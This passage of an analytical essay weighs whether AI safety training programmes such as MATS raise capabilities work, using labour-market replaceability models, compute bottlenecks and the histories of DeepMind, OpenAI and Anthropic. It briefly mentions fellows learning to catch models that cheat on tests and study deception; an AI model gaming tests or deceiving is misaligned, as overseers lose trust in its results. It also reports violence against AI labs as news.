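If 40 of the 120 people in each MATS round were narrowly admitted, two rounds would be enough to detect a large effect on safety work. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% in the share of people doing capabilities work would take 80 rounds, or about 27 years at three rounds a year, so no single programme can do it. If a third of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 were narrowly admitted, pooling all of their programmes would provide enough people in four or five years.

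These are minimum figures. Rejected applicants often try again. In 2026, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* If 30% of the near-misses later got into the same programme or a similar one, the measured difference would shrink by about 30% and the required sample would double. A full regression discontinuity analysis needs even more people because it must also estimate how careers vary with the score.

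A study can be useful even if it can't detect a change as small as two percentage points. In the earlier example, 100 alumni included 16 added safety workers. If the programme also raised capabilities entry by five points, it would add five capabilities workers, and it would do net harm only if each of them did more than about three times as much harm as a safety worker does good. A study with 430 people in each group would probably detect a rise of that size. Ruling out such a rise would address most critics' concerns, but not those of somebody who thinks one capabilities hire cancels out eight or more safety workers.

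A small study can miss a real effect, so failing to find a difference would not rule one out. The researchers would also have to report the largest increase consistent with their data.

Kidd raised several objections to the stronger alternative, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, the important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and a weaker cohort would be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants, because such a study wouldn't change who was admitted.

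A more serious limitation is that applicants near the admission cutoff may not be the ones who matter most. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good said that a camp with 15 places is mostly run for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Replying to another commenter's similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that such strong people would probably have entered the field anyway. That may be true of people who take jobs, but it is less convincing for founders. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says the company would not exist without MATS, and a comparison of borderline applicants would capture that effect only if he had been one of them. Such a comparison could also miss the most damaging moves into capabilities work, since frontier labs compete hardest for the strongest people.

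## Whether a lab would have hired someone else

Even if a study proved that a fellowship had sent five extra people to capabilities teams, funders wouldn't know how much AI progress those five had added. Suppose Hanna joins a frontier lab's pretraining team. If she had turned the job down, the lab would have offered it to the next candidate. On the simplest view, that candidate would have done the same work, so Hanna's choice made no difference to AI progress.

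There are good reasons to doubt this. The next candidate may be worse at the job than Hanna. If the lab hires everyone who is good enough, the team would have been one person smaller without her. And if she does displace somebody, that person may go to a rival lab, in which case the two labs together still gain a worker.

### 80,000 Hours on replaceability

80,000 Hours used to teach something close to the simplest view. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would have done many of them. At times it went further and suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is usually near zero, which it offered as a partial defence of taking jobs that might do harm.

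80,000 Hours gave up that defence in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It still accepted that the true effect of taking a job is smaller than it looks, but pointed out that nobody knows how much smaller, and that even half of a large harm is still large. It also objected on moral grounds that shooting somebody is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. It apologised for correcting the idea so late, and feared that people may have passed up valuable jobs because they believed somebody else would do them just as well.

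80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024) rejects the argument that taking a harmful lab job makes no difference because so many people apply. A lab probably has reason to think the person it picks will do better than the runner-up, and the labs' high pay and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. The article's rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up the arrival of world-changing AI, though it allows exceptions and sums up the choice as "it's complicated".

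Koehler (2024) announced the revision, writing that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about lab jobs. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people already at the labs that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". People with rare expertise are, almost by definition, hard to replace.

80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in a decision. That is fair advice for one person considering a job offer, but a funder deciding whether to train hundreds of people needs at least a rough estimate of replaceability. Labour economics offers a way to make one.

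### How much one extra worker adds

Treat the capabilities jobs at all the labs as a single market. Two numbers describe how it responds to pay:

- D, the size of the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which labs increase the number of people they want when pay falls by 1%.
- S, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when pay falls by 1%.

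L people work in this market, and one more person becomes willing to work there at any likely rate of pay. Pay then falls by a tiny fraction, x, until the number of jobs again matches the number of workers. At the lower pay, labs want D × L × x more people. Meanwhile S × L × x of the other workers leave or never join, so the workforce grows by 1 − S × L × x. The two must be equal:

D × L × x = 1 − S × L × x

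This gives L × x = 1 ÷ (D + S), and therefore:

Rise in total employment = D × L × x = D ÷ (D + S)

The remainder, S ÷ (D + S), is the replaceability term r in the net-effect formula. The table shows two cases for an invented market of 10,000 people who each earn $500,000 a year.

| D | S | Fall in each person's yearly pay | Rise in total employment | Others who leave or never join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
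| 1 | 0.5 | $33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a programme sends ten extra people into capabilities jobs, the labs' total staff grows by about seven in one case and by two in the other.

Only the ratio of D to S matters. If the labs had a fixed number of posts, D would be 0, and Hanna would add only the amount by which she outperformed the runner-up. If they would hire any number of good people at current pay, D would be enormous, and she would add nearly one whole worker.

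The elasticities have to be for the labs as a group. A single lab can attract more staff fairly easily by outbidding its rivals, so the supply of workers to that lab is very elastic. But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't increase the total number of researchers at the labs.

### Ordinary engineers and rare researchers

A rise of 0.67 is the better guess for rare senior researchers, and 0.2 for ordinary engineers. Higher pay can't quickly produce more people who have run a very large training job, because only a few companies own enough chips to learn on. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on AI pay, a recruiter guesses that about 200 people in China could lead such a job.

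Labs therefore bid for the same few people. 钟 (2026) reports in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known scientists within three days in June 2026, John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. Four companies have also hired more than 80 professors away from American universities in the past few years. The largest pay packages reported in the press are $300 million over four years, though 钟 warns that such figures are inflated.

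The most famous of these offers is disputed. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an essay on who sets AI salaries, describes reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large.

Ordinary engineers are easier to find. According to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026), Anthropic spends more than $100,000 a month per employee. Even if senior staff raise the average considerably, pay near this level can attract good programmers from across the software industry, which makes S high.

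D is probably low for engineers, because their pay is small beside the labs' other costs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A thousand extra employees at $100,000 a month would cost $1.2 billion a year, about 3% of that spending at an annual rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also had $131 billion on hand. A 10% fall in engineers' pay would hardly change how many Anthropic wanted.

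A lab's demand for senior researchers may not respond much to pay either, since it needs only one head of pretraining. But if the elasticity of demand (D) is 0.2 and the elasticity of supply (S) is 0.1, total employment still rises by 0.67 for each extra researcher. Senior people are hard to replace because their supply responds even less to pay than demand does. All these elasticities are guesses, but most programme alumni start out much closer to the ordinary engineers.

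Hiring figures alone don't show how much a lab's workforce has grown. Citing data from People in AI, 宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, but some of that growth came from other labs, and only the rest added to the total number of researchers across labs.

Moves between labs can still speed up AI, because researchers take their knowledge to the new lab while their old colleagues keep it at the previous one. 华尔街见闻 reports that Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's training of models that handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough with such models. The move didn't change the total number of researchers at the two companies, but it gave ByteDance much of Alibaba's experience. A new fellowship graduate has no lab secrets to bring to a first lab job, but may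 well have some to bring to a second.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists a rare chance to study displacement among scientists. In a 2012 summary of one such study, NBER, an American economic research institute, reported that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians had emigrated and about 30% of them had settled in the United States.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose research overlapped with that of the Soviet newcomers to Americans whose research did not. Those who faced this competition became less productive. They were more likely to move to a weaker institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. American mathematicians produced less in total, the newcomers made up the gap, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence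 that mathematics in the United States as a whole had grown much.

We would expect this result if D is close to 0. Mathematics departments could not create hundreds of posts when hundreds of brilliant people arrived, so newcomers and locals competed for roughly the same number of places as before. Many of these émigrés were renowned, which is a reason not to assume that outstanding people always add to the total.

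The case for displacement is weaker at the labs than in mathematics, because Anthropic could more than double its researchers in a year, which no mathematics department could do. But the labs ration computing power, and a shortage of chips can limit what an extra researcher adds, much as a shortage of posts did in mathematics.

### When chips are scarce

AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. If a lab's chips are all busy, a new engineer's experiments have to wait or take the place of a colleague's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

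Pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A lab that doubles its researchers but not its chips makes progress 46% faster, since 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. If it instead loses half of its research chips, each additional researcher adds 27% less progress. In a lab with 1,000 equally good researchers and a fixed stock of chips, one more researcher speeds up progress by about 0.055%. This adds roughly five hours of progress over a year, or one hour if total employment rises by only 0.2 of a researcher.

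It is hard to tell from outside whether chips are getting scarcer for each researcher. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, faster than its research staff. But much of that compute serves customers, and researchers must now share the rest with AI systems. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, reports that Claude already helps Anthropic's engineers write code, run experiments and handle parts of model training.

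The best outside evidence on how much this help matters comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

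In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli argues that if a lab's researchers became more productive, the lab would give them correspondingly more chips. He calculates that AI itself deserves less than half the credit once this extra compute is counted.

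Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Because training compute also contributes to progress, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter about equally in finding new methods, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which brings her very uncertain estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

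AI could raise or lower the value of adding one more person, depending on whether it speeds people up or does their jobs. The figures below come from Tadepalli's model and assume that AI raises research labour tenfold. Each compares the progress that one more person adds with what they would have added without AI.

| | Same research compute | Ten times the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes each person ten times as fast | 3.5 times as much | 10 times as much |
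| AI does the work of nine extra people for each person | 0.35 times as much | No change |

Cotra imagines researchers sped up so that each lives through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. That is plausible for someone who decides which experiments to run. An engineer who mainly turns other people's ideas into code does work much closer to what AI now does by itself, and would add less than before unless the lab bought a lot more chips. So AI probably widens the gap between what ordinary hires and rare ones contribute.

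### Why one insight could still matter

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason to worry about the rare hire. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, although he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

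Some of Kaplan's figures appear in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses these figures to show how much reinforcement learning can add after pretraining. This counts against the advice in 80,000 Hours' 2024 revision that described work after pretraining as less likely to speed up the arrival of transformative AI.

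If better methods matter this much, a single discovery can outweigh years of one researcher's ordinary work. Suppose a lab's methods double in efficiency every six months, and one researcher finds a trick that adds another 20%. The trick is worth about seven weeks of normal progress. An average researcher in the lab of 1,000, who adds five hours of progress a year, would need about 240 years to match it. Even if only one recruit in 240 found such a trick, it would add as much per recruit, on average, as a year of that recruit's ordinary work.

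Some tricks also become more valuable later, as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design in which only part of a network handles each piece of text. That design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

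But ideas are replaceable too. If a colleague or a rival would have found the same trick three months later, the lab is seven weeks ahead for those three months, and then most of the lead disappears. Christiano defended his work on RLHF this way. The defence is stronger when several groups are already close to the idea, because a discovery speeds up AI most when nobody else was working towards it.

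This means a programme's average alumnus in a capabilities job probably adds little, but one exceptional alumnus could add more than all the others combined. A single value of r can't describe both cases.

### Is a safety-trained hire different?

A fellowship can add to capabilities work even if it doesn't cause anyone to join a lab, and a study that recorded only where people worked would miss this effect. If ten alumni were going to labs anyway and the training makes each of them 10% more productive, the labs gain the output of one extra worker. After accounting for displacement, the gain is between 0.2 and 0.67 of a worker.

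Safety training may also teach skills that a lab's next choice would lack. RLHF is the obvious precedent, since it began as alignment research and also made models more useful. Reinforcement learning works only if a model's score reflects what its developers want. Someone who has spent a fellowship catching models that cheat on tests knows a lot about how scores go wrong, and could be unusually useful to a team that trains models this way.

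On the other hand, the runner-up may have no interest in AI risks, and so be less likely than Hanna to object to a dangerous release. 80,000 Hours treats this kind of influence as a possible bonus rather than a big reason to take a job. It also warns that colleagues may talk her out of her worries, and that pay that rewards staying can keep people in jobs they think they should leave.

Skill is the safer of the two differences to count on, because labs choose people for their skill and reward them for using it. Few capabilities teams would choose Hanna on the grounds that she might want to slow them down.

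### Displacement in safety jobs

Replaceability applies to safety jobs too, so it is inconsistent to invoke it only to excuse work at a lab. If a non-profit has money and supervisors for three junior researchers, it will hire three whether or not Hanna applies. Because experienced supervisors are scarce, the number of junior posts probably depends little on the number of good candidates. A rise of 0.2 may be about right here too.

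The earlier example of 100 alumni had 16 additional safety workers and 2 additional capabilities workers before allowing for replacement. The table applies displacement to both groups.

| Rise in total employment per safety hire | Rise per capabilities hire | Safety workers gained | Capabilities workers gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 8:1 |
| 0.67 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 27:1 |
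| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 8:1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.4:1 |

If displacement is equal on both sides, the ratio stays the same but the benefit falls by four fifths. The programme looks worst if safety posts are scarce while labs hire nearly everyone they can find, which is roughly what people mean when they say the labs have the money. Even then, the programme does more good than harm at Kidd's lower exchange rate of 5.

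The applicants whom alumni displace also affect the ratio. In the case with 0.2 on both sides, the 16 alumni take safety jobs from about 13 other people. Some of those 13 will find or create other safety work, but labs want their skills. If a quarter of them take capabilities jobs, the labs' total staff grows by a further 0.6 people, and the ratio drops from 8:1 to about 3:1.

Even when displaced candidates stay in useful work, it may not be the work the new hire cares about. The essay *replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job from an equally suitable candidate may mostly advance that candidate's priorities. If Hanna takes a post studying deception in AI models, and the person she beat works on AI law instead, her decision has mainly added a worker to AI law.

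Displacement matters least for the safety jobs that employers struggle to fill. 80,000 Hours says that safety roles at frontier labs can be very hard to hire for because they require great skill, a good understanding of the risks and sometimes many years of experience. An alumnus who can fill such a role, or lead a team with places for several juniors, may add most of a worker to the safety workforce, or more than one. Few people can do that straight after a 12-week fellowship. Much of the benefit of training beginners therefore comes years later, which will be too late if AI transforms the world first.

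## Public outreach, hype and the founding of AI labs

The most serious criticism of field-building is that it helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an alumnus takes a job that a lab would have filled anyway, displacement limits the harm. This defence is weaker for someone who founds a lab or persuades an investor to fund one.

A warning about advanced AI usually combines two claims: that machines may soon do almost anything people can, and that this could end in catastrophe. Investors who believe only the first see an enormous business opportunity, and governments see a weapon that a rival might get first. People who believe both may conclude that someone careful should build the technology before someone careless does. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that drawing attention to AGI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it for both kinds of reason, and that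 the founders of AI companies tend to combine them. Their rivals then speed up too, even if they have never read a warning, because they see a competitor hiring and spending.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg already knew the arguments that AGI could be dangerous. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* that Legg had been an early member of LessWrong and had given talks warning about the risks.

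DeepMind's first major investor, Peter Thiel, had links to the same circle. According to the New Statesman (2025), he was an early funder of the institute run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter on Ngo's essay thinks Hassabis probably met Thiel in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference.

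In the surviving account of the pitch, Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel at a party and won him over by talking about chess, particularly the different strengths of the bishop and the knight (Business Insider (2023), citing *The New York Times*). The institute may have brought the two men together, but there is no sign that fear of AI led Thiel to invest. According to the same commenter, Yudkowsky had by then turned from promoting AI to worrying about it, but the institute as a whole had not. If the institute's events helped DeepMind, enthusiasm for AI may deserve as much of the blame as warnings about it.

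Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearer case of a worried investor. He put money into DeepMind and Anthropic because he thought AI was a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He now considers that strategy a failure. But Fortune (2020) reports that Tallinn and Elon Musk both first became afraid of superhuman AI through investing in DeepMind. Tallinn's own explanation of his motives deserves more weight than a magazine's summary, though he gave it with hindsight. His money was not decisive in any case. Tallinn has said that his fund joined only DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

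### OpenAI

The evidence on OpenAI is better, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. When Sam Altman proposed the project to Musk, Google already owned DeepMind. Altman wrote that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Altman's stated reason for acting was thus distrust of a particular developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise says in Windows Central that the founders did not trust Hassabis with so much power and wanted a counterweight. The emails, which show the founders worrying that Hassabis might become a "dictator", are stronger evidence because Kokotajlo joined years later.

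The founders also knew the literature on AI risk. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated OpenAI's founding, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Court documents quoted under Ngo's essay show that Hassabis challenged Musk's plan to make AGI open to everyone by citing a critical essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, answered in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. So OpenAI's leaders knew of this objection from the safety community and partly accepted it, but carried on.

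It is much harder to show that the warnings were decisive. One commenter thinks Altman simply saw a chance to gain power. Even then, the warnings may have mattered, because they gave him an argument that appealed to Musk, a rich and frightened donor. But if *Fortune* is right, Musk's fear came from his experience as an investor, and his distrust of Google might have been enough to motivate him without Bostrom's book.

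### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from inside the safety field. Dario Amodei was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential research agenda. He then led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, arguing in part that better safety research needed more capable models. He and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021.

Some of the first money also came from people who feared AI. Tallinn invested early, as did Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Tallinn says the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought its $500 million of non-voting shares later, although it is often listed among the first backers. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* reports that Hassabis was an early investor too.

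The case that field-building produced a lab is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for either of the others. It is less clear how much Anthropic's founding sped up AI, because its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI. Ngo credits the company with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. But he argues that Amodei's earlier racing on OpenAI's behalf helped create the problem that Anthropic says it exists to solve.

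Ngo also describes how a safety researcher who knew what OpenAI had found spread the race to DeepMind without starting a new company. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. He told his new colleagues to do better, and in 2020 he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

| Lab | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
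| DeepMind | Legg warned about AGI before co-founding it. Thiel funded both DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute. | DeepMind would have started later or stayed smaller without the institute's circle. |
| OpenAI | Altman told Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that someone other than Google should build it first. | Warnings moved the founders more than rivalry or ambition did. |
| Anthropic | Its founders had worked on safety. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early. | It sped up AI by more than its founders would have done at OpenAI. |

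The three foundings are linked, since OpenAI was a reaction to DeepMind and Anthropic broke away from OpenAI. If field-building was essential to DeepMind, it may be partly responsible for all three labs. But if DeepMind would have existed anyway, much of the race might have followed without any help from the safety movement.

### Who should get the blame, and the credit?

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote in 2026 that, loosely speaking, all three labs resulted from building up the field concerned with existential risk. The commenter thought field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if the labs are counted among its effects, but was not sure they should be.

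Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the founding of the labs must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. She doubts that the absence of field-building would have delayed AI enough to give society much more useful time. She guesses that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less awareness of them and less time to prepare.

Oliver Habryka was less confident. He found it "pretty plausible", but not obvious, that the total is strongly negative even if the labs count. He weighed the labs against the movement's public record of having worried about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and against its role as one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up. Remmelt Ellen quotes an older, gloomier statement whose writer would feel better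 about a world without the three labs, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks the community had quite a large effect on when advanced AI will arrive.

Habryka's demand that people count benefits as broadly as costs is fair, but it doesn't settle how much of either would have happened anyway. For that, both sides need to imagine the same world, one in which nobody had organised to warn about AI. Let A be the number of years by which the movement brought dangerous AI forward, and D the number of years by which it brought forward serious work on safety. Then:

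Change in time to prepare = D − A

If the movement brought AI forward by three years and safety work forward by ten, the world has seven more years to prepare. But if other people would have started the safety work only two years later without the movement, the world has one year less.

Neither side estimates both numbers. Bergal argues that A is small, but does not ask how soon academics or officials would have started worrying without the movement. In the short version of the argument, the critic counts the labs in full and leaves out D.

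A may well be larger than Bergal allows. People at each lab could say that someone else would build the technology if they refrained, and each could have been right. But Ngo points out that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the main candidates for "someone else" were also researchers who claimed to care about alignment and used the same excuse. Anyone judging the movement as a whole therefore has to consider what would have happened without any of them. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Google's leaders had rejected a plan to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT.

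*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a reply to Ngo, doubts that the community could have controlled the race. On an index of model capabilities, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. These results show how quickly other labs could follow, but they are poor evidence that those labs would have gone first, especially since xAI belongs to Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI.

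D and A are also connected, which helps Bergal. Suppose that, without the movement, serious safety work would have begun only when a product like ChatGPT appeared. If the movement made that product arrive A years sooner, it made outsiders worry A years sooner too, and A cancels out. What remains is the movement's head start before ChatGPT, k years, minus the number of years, g, by which competition has since shortened the wait for dangerous AI:

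Change in time to prepare = k − g

With a head start of ten years and one year lost to competition, the world gains nine years, but this can still be a net loss in person-years. If 50 people worked on safety during the ten early years and 1,000 would have worked on it during the lost year, the movement gained 500 person-years and lost 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the field was tiny before ChatGPT. Someone who thinks safety depends on slow conceptual work, as Soares does, should therefore value the head start more than someone who thinks it depends on the number of people working on it.

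Bergal also argues that safety programmes can add little to the excitement about AI from now on, because so many people already invest in it for ordinary commercial reasons. Ngo's figures support her, although he uses them for a different purpose. AI investment accounted for 39% of growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas.

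Her argument is less reassuring about governments, which could still start or expand national AI projects. Ngo lists the effort to make Washington take AGI much more seriously as one of the mistakes the field is repeating. He has also met several people in AI governance who are considering a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. The reply to Ngo disagrees about Washington, arguing that government action may be one of the few ways to restrain companies such as xAI.

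### The dispute over a mass movement

Safety advocates used to work mainly through experts, and kept quiet partly for fear of starting a race. Some now want to organise the public. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* describes the hope that wider concern would put pressure on decision-makers who otherwise show little interest. The main objection to such outreach is that it could lead to worse policy, not that it could speed up AI.

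In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. Movements need simple demands that stay the same, but useful AI policy keeps changing. If campaigners had rallied people behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, they would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. A change of demand by AI campaigners would look like betrayal, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

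Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies, and those issues are easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI.

Leicht's most original argument is that safety funders could discredit existing public support by organising populist groups. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon, looked like genuine grassroots feeling. If safety funders had already been organising populist groups, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. He prefers narrow organisations that represent a particular group, such as artists or young people, and he wants funders of expert work to avoid movement-building altogether.

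Supporters of a movement answer that working quietly has not achieved lasting results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Donald Trump's administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Meanwhile, investors and AI executives have backed Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds that has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress is bound to legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

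They also cite other movements. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew much attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, which is hard when both depend on the same funders. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. That campaign took twenty years to get from its first committee to a ban on the slave trade, longer than many people in AI safety think is left.

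In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Both sides can cite the case, but a single attack can't show which is right. For Leicht's side, it illustrates how one person's actions can discredit everyone who shares the cause. *Transformer* argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism did not lead to the violence one might have expected.

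Polls suggest the public is already wary of AI, though not because of extinction risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023. In a poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A broad movement would therefore have to lead with jobs, children and data centres. That makes Leicht's fear of a takeover realistic, but it also supports McCoy's view that campaigns about extinction risk will make no progress without allies.

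Leicht is probably right that safety funders are the wrong people to organise a mass movement. But the Senate vote, his own example, shows how much broad public pressure can achieve. A mass movement also carries little risk of speeding up AI directly, because a parent who objects to a nearby data centre is unlikely to found or finance a lab. The warnings that contributed to the AI race reached a few people with money or rare skills. Introductory workshops for elite audiences, which Bergal would like to see more of, therefore call for more caution about this risk than street protests do.

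### What recent warnings have done

Bergal lists *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among recent popular works on AI risk. Her post does not measure their effects, and there is little evidence from other sources.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has the clearest link to acceleration. It predicted AGI within a few years and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. According to *What just happened?*, the fund recently invested $400 million to try to break a key bottleneck in chip production. That is little compared with what the big technology companies spend, but money aimed at a bottleneck can have an outsized effect. Other investors might have made the same bet, since anyone trying to buy chips would notice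 a shortage.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed story in which American and Chinese AI projects race towards superintelligence. Ngo objects that a later scenario, *AI 2040*, treats such a race as the default and makes the alternative look naive. The same objection seems to apply to *AI 2027*. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* defends *AI 2040* by noting that it also considers regulation at home without waiting for a treaty, and that the United States and the Soviet Union did not simply trust each other either. A survey of readers could begin to show whether a story about a race makes officials want to win it or to prevent it.

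*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, leaves the least room for the idea that a careful company should build superintelligence first, because it argues that nobody can do so safely with present methods. Its reception was mixed. The New Statesman reviewer called Yudkowsky "not a serious person", but in February 2026 he and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders. The next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

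A 2023 *Time* article by Yudkowsky led John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, to become a full-time campaigner. The Center for AI Safety later hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

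The effects of such works can also take years to appear. In 2015 somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. The book, which had also helped to inspire OpenAI, helped lead him to found Apollo Research eight years later. Apollo is now one of the organisations that check OpenAI's models.

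## Whether fast growth lowers the quality of the field

Hobbhahn founded a company eight years after getting a free book. Programmes now expect to train more than 2,000 research fellows in a year, and critics fear that such fast growth causes dilution. "Dilution" covers several complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

One complaint is that newcomers are less able than the people already in the field. A weak researcher might publish a flawed test for deception, and a company that relies on it could release a model it should have held back. A second complaint is that newcomers defer too much to their mentors. Very able people can do this too, and backing many projects helps less if the projects share the same mistakes.

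Critics also say the field has too few mentors and jobs for the people it trains. This shortage is the most direct link between fast growth and capabilities spillover, because some people who cannot find safety work may go to the labs.

### When the average falls and the total rises

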